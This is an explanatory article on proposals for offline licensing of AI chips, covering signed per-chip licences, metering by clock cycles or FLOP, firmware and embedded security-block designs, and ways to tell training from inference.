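# Offline licensing of AI training compute, and how it differs from online and cloud-based controls

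## What an offline licence for AI chips is

Offline licensing is a proposed way of controlling the specialised chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence. Each chip needs an operating licence, which is a signed digital permit for that one chip to do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until its owner supplies another licence. The chip checks the licence itself, without a network connection. The licensing authority, which could be a regulator, a company or a group of states, would decide who gets licences and sign them. The published designs date from 2024 and 2025, and no one is known to have used one to govern AI chips.

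### Training runs, chips and clusters

Developers train an AI model by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does some task well. The whole process is called a training run, and its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any system they trained with more than 10^26 operations.

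AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. No single chip could get through 10^26 operations in a useful time. A chip that performs 10^15 a second would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. A hundred thousand such chips, sharing the job and never idle, would need under twelve days. Developers therefore join AI chips into clusters, with fast links between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses, and reports that the computing power behind the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

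The main argument for governing AI through its hardware is that nobody can copy a chip such as Nvidia's H100, while anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it round the world in minutes. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that a few firms dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies some of the machinery. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Chips are therefore easier to count and withhold than the other ingredients of AI, but that does not make them easy to control once somebody has bought them.

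### Operating licences and export licences

An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad. The United States requires one to ship advanced AI chips to many destinations. The licence governs the shipment, and once the chips have arrived, its effectiveness depends on inspectors, courts and the buyer's honesty. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that a smuggling ring had sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China in unmarked boxes. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), they valued the equipment diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at about $510 million and said the accused used replica servers to fool inspectors. Exame reports no court ruling on these claims.

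An operating licence, by contrast, is a file that the chip reads. O'Gara and colleagues call it "unrelated" to export approval, and legally it is, since a chip could need either one without the other. But a government could tie them together. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests doing so for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Under its staged plan, those chips would carry an early form of operating licence linked to the terms of the export licence. A smuggled chip would still run on arrival, but only until its allowance ran out, and its new holder would have to deceive the authority to get more.

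### Signatures, firmware and air gaps

A licence is a small file that would be easy to forge without a digital signature. The licensing authority computes the signature from the contents of the licence and a private key, which is a secret number it holds. The authority can give the matching public key to anyone, and that key is used to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the file since. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. The chip needs only the public key, so an attacker who cuts it open finds no secret to steal, as Petrie (2025) observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

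In the simplest designs, the licence check is carried out by the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware and runs it. An owner who could replace the firmware could remove the check, so the chip also needs secure boot. This tests at start-up whether the firmware bears the manufacturer's signature, and the chip does not start if the test fails. Firmware from before the licensing scheme would also bear a genuine signature, so the design needs rollback protection too, a one-way version counter that stops the chip from loading firmware older than a set version. These are established techniques. CNAS notes, for example, that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications.

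In attestation, the chip instead uses its own private key to sign a report about its state, such as its firmware version, and an outsider checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer keeps on file. This lets the authority check whether an owner has installed the licensing firmware without relying on the owner's word.

A data centre is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the outside. Operators accept the inconvenience because the air gap keeps out hackers. It also stops regulators from using methods that depend on an outside network connection, though people can still carry files in and out.

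### Licence, meter and action

Every scheme of this kind has three parts: a licence, a meter, and an action that follows when the chip's allowance (the amount of use it has left) reaches zero. The meter is the part of the chip that counts use and reduces the allowance. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out these parts in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). O'Gara and colleagues describe actions ranging from a complete shutdown to a limit on one function, such as moving data to and from memory.

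Proposals differ on what a licence should count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a budget of floating-point operations (FLOP). *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) instead proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.

A chip in an air-gapped data centre has a device ID, a serial number that the owner can read but should not be able to change. The owner sends this ID to the licensing authority, by email if need be, perhaps with a statement of the chip's location and purpose. If the authority approves, it writes a file that contains the device ID, a licence number and an allowance, and signs the file with its private key. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

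Somebody then copies the file to a storage device and carries it into the building, a delivery method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance has run out, it searches its memory for an unused licence and checks any it finds. The device ID must match the chip's own. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has accepted before, so the owner can't use the same file twice. The allowance must be a sensible amount, so a negative one would fail. The signature must match both the file's contents and the public key in the firmware.

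If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to the meter and begins normal work. The meter falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. If there is none, the chip outputs an error message and does no more computing until somebody supplies one.

### Why the scheme works by expiry

An authority can't rely on an "off" command to stop chips that fall into the wrong hands, because the command may never reach them. The chips it most wants to stop may be in a place it has not found, behind shielding that blocks radio signals, with no cable to the outside. Petrie gives this as the reason for building what engineers call a deadman's switch, in which the machine stops unless it repeatedly receives permission to continue. The authority can then withdraw permission by doing nothing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees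 for AI Compute* (2025) makes the same argument for time-limited licences, since refusing to renew one amounts to revoking it.

The drawback is that an honest owner loses the use of the chips, just as a smuggler would, if licences arrive late because a courier or the authority's own office has failed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken channel or find another. But longer licences also delay the effect of a refusal, because the chip can keep running until it has used up the licensed use it has left.

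The stop time is how long chips can keep running after the authority stops issuing licences. For the chip above, it is nearly eight days if a licence has just been loaded, and about a month if the owner has three more valid licences saved. Petrie calls saving licences in this way stockpiling. It works because licences in the 2024 design are counted in clock cycles and have no date on them, so they expire only when those cycles are used up.

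### Two meanings of "offline"

A chip's owner can keep a stock of unused licences only because the authority can issue them in advance. The authority signs a batch, the owner brings it into the facility, and the chip uses the licences without further contact with the authority until they run out. For this to be safe, the chip must record the licences it has used in memory that its owner cannot tamper with.

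Writers also use "offline" for an arrangement that requires much more communication with the licensing authority. The chip generates a request containing a nonce, a number it uses only once. The owner carries the request to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that nonce, and the owner carries the licence back to the chip. Petrie proposed this in 2024 as a fallback for chips without secure memory. In the 2025 design it became the main method, and the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so every restart requires a new request. One calculation in the 2025 paper assumes two licences a day for each of the chip's checking circuits, which would require frequent courier trips at an air-gapped site.

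The extra trips give the authority tighter control, because a file that answers one request is useless for any other and an owner cannot stockpile them. A chip that stayed switched on might still build up a reserve of approved work if the authority approved its requests faster than the chip did the work. In both versions, the chip checks the licence without a live connection, which is all "offline" strictly means here. An owner who has a network can send the same files over it.

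Both versions differ from online check-ins and cloud-based controls, which also apply to chips after they are sold. An online check-in requires an installed chip to contact a server. In the most common proposal, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. An air-gapped chip cannot reply, and a chip that fails to reply keeps working unless its hardware also contains some kind of lock. Data centre operators apply cloud-based controls to customers who use their chips remotely, for instance by turning some of them away. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access by Chinese firms presses operators abroad to do this. Cloud-based controls depend on the operator's cooperation, whereas an offline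 licence is meant to bind the operator too, because the lock is inside the operator's own machine.

### Origin and present state

The proposal grew out of American export controls. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later asked for ideas on technical mechanisms that might support the restrictions. The RAND working paper of January 2024 looked for features that could exempt a chip from the controls, and used the name "offline licensing". On 8 January 2024 CNAS published a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that described "operating licenses" which a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. Both were broad surveys. James Petrie's paper of April 2024 turned the idea into a specific, minimal design that a manufacturer might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. A year later O'Gara and colleagues still described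 research on licensing for AI hardware as "nascent", although they could point to a similar commercial practice, Intel's sale of licences that unlock extra functions on its processors.

Since then, only monitoring has reached the market. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are and how they are running. TechRadar reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. In late 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out AI computing. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia maintains that its chips contain no remote shut-off at all.

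American legislation so far does not require an offline licence either. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package with few changes, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

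## Deciding what a licence permits

The designer of a licensing scheme first has to choose what the chip will count and how much of it one licence allows. O'Gara and colleagues list seven measures, and the work each would track, in a table adapted from the RAND working paper of January 2024. Much of that work is matrix multiplication, the multiplying of large grids of numbers, which makes up most of AI computing. The table below follows their list and adds the main way each count could mislead an authority.

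| Measure | What a high count points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Heavy use of the chip | The count rises just as fast while the chip waits for data |
| Energy | Heavy use of the chip | Climate models and other scientific work also draw a lot of power |
| Floating-point operations | Accurate matrix multiplication | The count leaves out work done with whole numbers |
| Whole-number (integer) operations | Fast matrix multiplication | Many ordinary programs use them too |
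| Memory traffic | Movement of a model's numbers, intermediate results and training data | A finished model also has to read its numbers from memory |
| Traffic between chips | A model spread over several chips | The developer may be training the model or only running it |
| Traffic between a chip and its host computer | Loading of data, saving of half-trained models, training across chips | Any program with a lot of data to load looks similar |

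Petrie gives four reasons for choosing clock cycles. They are the closest of the measures to time in use, which is simple to write rules about. His design only has to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. Every AI chip can count cycles. Chips probably contain several clocks, and the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering. He expects the firmware to be simpler than the limits Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because those had to recognise a particular kind of work.

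The authority could learn more from other counts, many of which chips already keep. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But these counters are meant for debugging, and users can reset them. Ansari rates a meter that could withstand tampering by a hostile owner as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. O'Gara and colleagues see value in metering several quantities at once, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently, and a regulator could focus on different quantities if the inputs that matter to AI changed.

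### What goes into the file

Petrie's sample licence contains a device ID, a licence number, an allowance and a signature. An authority might also want to set conditions on the place, the named user or the purpose. Petrie's application form can include questions about all of these, but the answers only help an official to decide. They do not appear in the sample licence, and a chip could not enforce them without a way to check them. Even an expiry date requires a clock that keeps real time when the power is off and that the owner cannot slow down. A condition on place requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's location, and a condition on purpose requires the chip to recognise what kind of program it is running. Without such checks, an owner can win approval for one purpose, switch to another and keep the chips running until the allowance is gone.

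### Converting cycles into training runs

Rules about AI training usually set limits in FLOP, so an authority that licenses clock cycles has to convert between the two. The figures in this part are calculated from assumed speeds, not measured.

The 10^15 cycles in Petrie's sample licence last about 6.4 days at 1.8 billion cycles a second. An owner can make the licence last longer by slowing the clock, but this doesn't increase the total computation it allows.

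Getting from time to FLOP requires a guess at how hard the chips work. An H100 can perform at most 989 teraFLOP a second (989 × 10^12 operations) on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they reach 40% of that peak. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

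On 100,000 chips, that would take about 29 days. Each chip would run for about 4.5 × 10^15 cycles and so need five of Petrie's licences. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same cluster would pass that threshold in under three days.

The amount of computation a licence permits depends heavily on the assumption that chips run at 40% of peak. An owner with licences for 70 million chip-hours could perform 1.25 × 10^26 operations at 50% of peak and, in theory, 2.5 × 10^26 at 100%. A limit set in cycles therefore caps the work done only loosely.

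Licensing FLOP directly, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes, would remove that guess but leave another problem. The legal threshold applies to a model, while the meter counts everything one chip does, so a developer could divide a large run into pieces that each stay under a chip's cap. The same paper describes a possible remedy from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip. The processor would pass on every intermediate result with a receipt stating how much computation had gone into it. An auditor could then add up the receipts behind a finished model, back to its random starting weights. This hardware does not yet exist and, according to the paper, will likely need several years of research.

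### Training a model or running it

A licence for chip time does not distinguish between training a model and running a finished one (inference). This is the most serious weakness of the simple design, because most proposals aim to restrict large training runs while leaving companies free to serve their customers.

A company that runs 100,000 H100s all year to answer customers' questions would need licences for about 877 million chip-hours. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the authority grants the licences, it loses control over training, and if it refuses them, it shuts down the company's service. Chip-time licences therefore work well against a smuggler, who should have no chips at all, but badly as a limit on what a legitimate owner does.

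Training and inference differ physically. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that training takes about three times as much computation as inference for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at one time. Both require the chip to work forwards through the model, but training also requires it to work backwards to find how each of the model's numbers should change, which takes about twice as much computation as working forwards. Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this extra computation. That is true for a given number of tokens, but a chip's total energy use or cycle count does not show how many tokens it processed. A chip that trained on a million tokens could use as much energy as one that ran inference on three million.

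Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference hard to draw, even for someone with full access. A model produces many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that did well. Producing the attempts is inference. If generating a token takes one unit of computation and learning from it takes three, a developer who learns from every attempt uses a quarter of the computation for inference. A developer who learns from only one attempt in ten uses 77% (10 units in every 13), leaving aside the computation used for scoring.

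An authority that counted only the computing used to adjust the model would then miss most of the computing behind it. If it also counted the computing used to generate the text, it would have to know what the developer later did with that text, which no meter in the table records, because the same chips running the same program could be answering customers.

### Limiting how chips are joined

One proposed answer is to meter the traffic between chips. When many chips train a model together, each works out adjustments from its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their results, which produces heavy traffic. A licence could include a separate allowance for this traffic, and when it ran out, the chip could slow its links without affecting its other functions.

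Large models often do not fit on one chip, so running them produces traffic between chips, as training does. The pattern of the traffic may distinguish the two better than the amount. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types, and tested it on machines with up to eight chips. It identified at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training, even when the examples it learned from did not include that kind of disguise. It did worse with some disguises on single chips. But a licence that relied on patterns would need a much more complicated meter than one that adds up bytes.

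A blunter approach is to restrict how many chips can work together. In the "fixed set" design, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, where they communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and exchanges data with no more than a permitted number of them. Only the authority could raise that number, so it would fit naturally into a licence. The adjustable cap also makes breakdowns easier to handle, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and are awkward to replace in a sealed pod.

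In theory, the effect is large. A pod of 1,000 H100s, running at the 40% rate assumed above, would take eight years to perform 10^26 operations. But a hundred such pods could finish in 29 days if their owner found a way to train one model across all of them without losing speed.

Developers are getting better at training models across separate groups of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 work by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who did this with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that earlier methods needed and got comparable performance. The paper concludes that fixed sets may soon become much less effective, and recommends them only alongside a limit on total computation. Lawful developers also want to train across several sites, so an authority could not treat every link between clusters as a sign of evasion.

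O'Gara and colleagues expect that splitting training across sites would weaken licensing of individual chips less than it would weaken limits on cluster size, because each chip needs permission to run wherever it is. The authority would still have to add up the licences it had issued across sites and notice when several apparently separate owners were working on one model.

### Declaring the work and checking it later

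A licence could restrict what chips are used for without relying on the chips alone to enforce the restriction. The owner could declare what the chips will do, and the authority could ask for evidence of what they actually did before signing the next licence. In 2026, researchers tested several ways of gathering that evidence.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught between 43% and 87% of training runs that were disguised in ways new to it by someone who had studied an earlier version. These results assume that the readings have not been falsified. The owner's software normally handles the readings, so the hardware would have to protect and sign them.

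Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. Attempts to hide this activity cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The most successful escaped detection in up to about half of cases, but adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection to at least 98%.

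Both studies taught a program to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. This is closer to what a licence for a declared purpose would need. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

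The monitor's weak point was the set of recordings that defined permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm almost all the time the chip was idle, which would have alerted an inspector to the problem. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with openly declared training did not expose the problem, because it still detected that training. Inspectors would therefore need to own the probe and also control what a chip runs while they make the recordings.

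The tests differ greatly from training on a real cluster. The two probe studies each used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while large language models have many billions. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its training runs. Reinforcement learning updates should still leave a trace, but they occur between long stretches of real inference. Even a perfect detector of updates would not show where the training text came from.

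Checking afterwards also lets a developer do some prohibited training before the authority refuses a renewal. If the authority reviewed the evidence each time it renewed a 6.4-day licence, a developer could complete about a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips before the first refusal. That may be acceptable, since a fifth of a run is worth much less than a finished model. Access is probably the larger problem. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe to require continuous monitoring on site, which owners of air-gapped data centres have particular reason to resist.

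*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the timescale, and judges that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes one scheme that combines special verification hardware in each data centre with a separate facility that all parties have inspected and trust. That facility could analyse sensitive records without revealing their contents.

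### When the threshold goes out of date

Even a perfect count of training FLOP would measure only the size of a run, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from smaller runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halved every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips 29 days to train could be matched in 29 days with 25,000 chips two years later, and with about 3,100 after five years.

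Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. An authority that wants to watch only the leading developers should keep raising its threshold as their training runs grow, while one that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of the wrong hands should keep lowering it as that capability takes less computation to achieve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the second view, proposing that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly and lower it when a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less computation.

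Licences make such revisions fairly easy, because the authority can sign smaller allowances at the next renewal without changing the chips. Handling the consequences would be harder. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens to controls on dangerous AI capabilities as the cost of reproducing them falls. More people find a capability worth acquiring, and enforcement takes more work even if the rules stay the same. Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls delay the spread of these capabilities for a limited time. The same reasoning applies to chip licences, because each reduction in the threshold would bring in smaller owners with more varied reasons for using their chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that dangerous models may eventually be trainable on cheap consumer hardware, which their proposals would not cover.

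## Making the chip check its licence

A licence restrains a chip's owner only if the chip stops working without one. James Petrie has published the two most detailed designs for this. His 2024 paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts the check in the chip's firmware, so a manufacturer could add it to chips that customers already own. His 2025 design instead builds thousands of small checking circuits into new chips. The firmware version could arrive much sooner, but an owner would need to defeat only one check.

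### The firmware design

The licensing code is part of the firmware and runs straight after secure boot. It looks in long-term memory for a licence and accepts one only if the device ID, licence number, allowance and signature all pass its checks.

The firmware contains the public key used to check the licence's signature. An owner could try to replace it with their own key to sign their own licences, but that would change the firmware, and secure boot would prevent the chip from starting.

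The chip records the licence number before it adds the allowance to the meter. If it recorded the number only after the allowance ran out, an owner could cut the power just before then, restart the chip and load the same file again. But any loss of power destroys what is left of the allowance. An owner who restarts a chip two days into a 6.4-day licence loses the other 4.4 days and needs a new licence. Petrie notes that saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but an outsider cannot.

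While the chip is running, the firmware has to check the meter often enough to detect the moment it reaches zero and the allowance runs out. Petrie suggests tying this check to an operation that every program has to use, so no program can avoid it.

He does not specify how the chip would halt, because that depends on details of its architecture that manufacturers do not publish. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot is already an extreme kind of halt, since a chip that fails the test never starts. But they say researchers still need to learn how owners could get round such restrictions on current chips. The RAND working paper proposed a milder penalty. According to Ansari, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so a cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips would have the power of 1,000 licensed ones.

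### What today's chips provide

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. The chip must verify its firmware and block older versions, and it must have long-term memory that an attacker cannot easily change. He gives medium importance to attestation, to spare meters the chip can compare, and to packaging that reveals tampering.

Petrie checked whether existing chips qualify by consulting Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100. According to the passage he quotes, a component called the CEC checks the firmware before the chip may start and provides rollback protection. Since rollback protection needs secure memory to hold the minimum version number, he concludes that the H100 has both essential features.

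That inference is reasonable, but its source gives little detail. As Petrie acknowledges, the brief does not show how much of the secure memory is free. The passage also does not show whether the H100's own firmware could write to that memory. If the memory belongs to the CEC, the licensing code would need a protected way to reach it.

Attestation looks more promising. Ansari, drawing on the RAND working paper, describes an H100 that has secret keys fused into it at manufacture and can sign reports about its state. For chips already in use, those reports would need to include the version counter's value, because owners would have to raise the counter themselves when installing the licensing firmware.

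The same counter matters when someone finds a flaw in the licensing firmware. The manufacturer's signature on the flawed release remains valid, so an owner who benefits from the flaw could keep using that release indefinitely. Petrie proposes issuing a corrected version and telling owners to raise the counter. If an owner ignored the instruction, the authority could withhold further licences until it saw proof of the update. Withholding licences would work only if the flaw did not let the chip run without one.

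Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought deployment could begin within a year in the best case. He made these rough estimates in April 2024 without access to the chips' internal designs, and no manufacturer has announced such firmware since.

### A record that nobody can rewind

A chip that keeps a list of the licences it has used must store it in memory that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. If the list were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory's contents, use up a licence, and then write the old contents back so that the licence looked unused. Engineers call this a replay attack. Signing the list would not prevent it, because the old copy would also have a genuine signature.

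Petrie proposes storing the count of accepted licences in spare eFuses, which are tiny links on the chip that each hold one bit. The chip changes a bit by "blowing" the fuse, which nobody can undo. It blows another fuse each time it accepts a licence, so the owner cannot reset the count. Because each new licence requires blowing at least one fuse, 100 fuses can record at most 100 licences, whatever encoding the designer uses.

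Petrie guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s of unused bits". Over a five-year life, 100 bits allow one licence about every 18 days. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of bits, assuming the chip runs continuously at 1.8 billion cycles a second.

| Spare fuses | Average length of each licence | Clock cycles in each licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.8 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10^15 |
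| 300 | 6 days | 9.5 × 10^14 |
| 1,825 | 1 day | 1.6 × 10^14 |

Petrie's sample licence of 10^15 cycles would require about 284 fuses over five years. That is within his guess of how many fuses a chip has, but many chips might have fewer.

The shortage of fuses limits how quickly the authority can stop a cluster. If the authority refused new licences just after the chips had loaded 18-day ones, 100,000 H100s could still complete more than 60% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Shorter licences would let the authority stop the cluster sooner, but would use up the fuses before the chip wore out.

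Restarts make this worse, because each one discards the current licence and requires another fuse. If its owner restarted it once a week, a chip with 100 spare fuses would use them all in under two years and could not safely accept another licence. Petrie does not discuss this case, but a manufacturer would have to plan for it, since the chip might otherwise become useless halfway through its life.

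### Asking permission at every start

Petrie's fallback for chips without enough secure memory is the nonce exchange, in which the chip requests a new licence each time it starts. The authority can sign the request at once if it has already approved that chip, and the reply enables a set number of operations.

The nonce makes two of the earlier checks unnecessary. An old licence fails because it contains an old nonce, so the chip doesn't need a list of used licences. A licence copied from another chip fails because it contains that chip's nonce, so the file doesn't need a device ID, although the authority would still want to know which chip it was approving. But the chip does need a dependable source of random numbers. If an owner could force it to repeat a nonce, the old licence for that nonce would work again.

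The fallback also makes every restart depend on an outside party. Software could automate the exchange at a networked site, but at an air-gapped site the chips would sit idle after every power cut until a courier completed it.

### Thousands of checks in one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie addresses the main weakness of his earlier design. A firmware check is a single point of failure, so an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. The 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of "security blocks", small circuits placed among the ones that do the chip's ordinary work. Each block has its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance.

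When the chip powers on, every allowance is zero. Each block generates a nonce, and a controller elsewhere on the chip gathers the nonces and sends them off the chip, usually to the owner. The authority signs a licence for each nonce it approves. The controller delivers the licences to their blocks, and each block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

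The controller can be an ordinary processor, such as the small ones Nvidia already puts on its chips, because the blocks do not rely on it for security. If it altered a licence, the signature check would fail, and if it sent a licence to the wrong block, the nonce would not match. An owner who tampered with the controller could stop the chip from receiving licences but could not forge one.

Each block also performs a small task that the rest of the chip needs. It might add numbers, or direct packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. This prevents an attacker from cutting the blocks out and leaving the rest of the chip working, and it means that a chip whose blocks have halted will make errors or lose data. The designer can choose tasks that leave a little time to spare, so the blocks do not slow the chip down.

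Each allowance counts the operations that pass through one block, so heavily used blocks would probably run out before idle ones. An owner would have to renew all the licences before the busiest block's allowance reached zero. In the firmware design, by contrast, a single meter stops the entire chip and the owner gets a clear error message.

### The size of a security block

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a published design for smart cards that does this with about 9,000 logic gates (the basic circuits of a chip), or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator needs only about 70 transistors in one design he cites, and he estimates the total for a block at under 40,000.

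An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Petrie also uses this figure as the blocks' share of the chip's area, which assumes that their transistors are packed as densely as those in the rest of the chip. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the blocks would still take up little of the chip. The circuit can be small and slow because it has to check only one or two licences a day.

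The nonces are 128 bits long, so an accidental repeat is extremely unlikely. Petrie allows for 36 trillion earlier licences, which corresponds to 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, renewed twice a day for five years. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 1 in 10^25. This figure assumes that the generator is truly random, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness so that an attacker who biased one would gain little.

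The greater difficulty is in the engineering, because thousands of extra circuits would complicate the chip's layout and only the leading chip designers could include them. Petrie also warns that operators of air-gapped sites may object to sending out the nonces, because data that looks random could conceal secrets. He estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes a chip, which is consistent with a design of roughly 1,000 blocks. A design with 10,000 blocks would output 160 kilobytes a chip, or 16 gigabytes for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

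### Why redundancy favours the defender

In most computer security, an attacker needs to find only one way in, while the defender has to close all of them. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this, because the attacker must defeat them all without damaging the chip. If an attack on one block succeeds 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

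The calculation depends on failed attempts causing damage. If the attacker could retry each block without harm, failures would only delay the attack. Petrie therefore proposes detectors that wipe a block's allowance when they sense interference, and a layout in which altering the security circuit risks breaking the working circuit beside it.

It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie says every one in his introduction, but a majority in his description of the design. If software could steer work around the halted parts, an owner might disable only some of the blocks and accept a slower chip. To prevent this, Petrie proposes inspecting the layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes through several blocks.

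Redundancy does not protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. An error in the signature circuit, or a stolen signing key, would let an attacker unlock all 10,000 at once. The blocks would also have to work reliably for honest owners. If one block in a million developed a fault that stopped it from accepting licences, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the usual methods of testing chip components to control the risk.

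### Blocks with different weaknesses

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in the same chip to guard against shared flaws. Some could use different public-key methods, including ones designed to withstand quantum computers, which might break today's common methods. He also sketches three blocks that each leave out something the main design relies on.

Outsiders find it difficult to confirm that a random-number generator is truly random, so a block could do without one and form its nonce from a permanent ID and a count of the licences it has used. It would store the count in antifuses, which are one-way bits like eFuses. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses in every block. This brings back the firmware design's memory requirement, though a new chip could include enough from the start. Writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the block. An attacker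 who disabled that supply might stop the count from rising, and the block would then produce the same nonce twice.

Instead of public-key cryptography, the block and the authority could share a 256-bit secret key, which the authority would use to create licences and the block would use to check them. This method, AES-256, does not depend on the mathematics that quantum computers are expected to undermine in common public-key systems. But the chip would then contain secrets that an attacker could try to read. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an attacker who read one key could unlock only one block. The authority would then have to guard thousands of keys for each chip.

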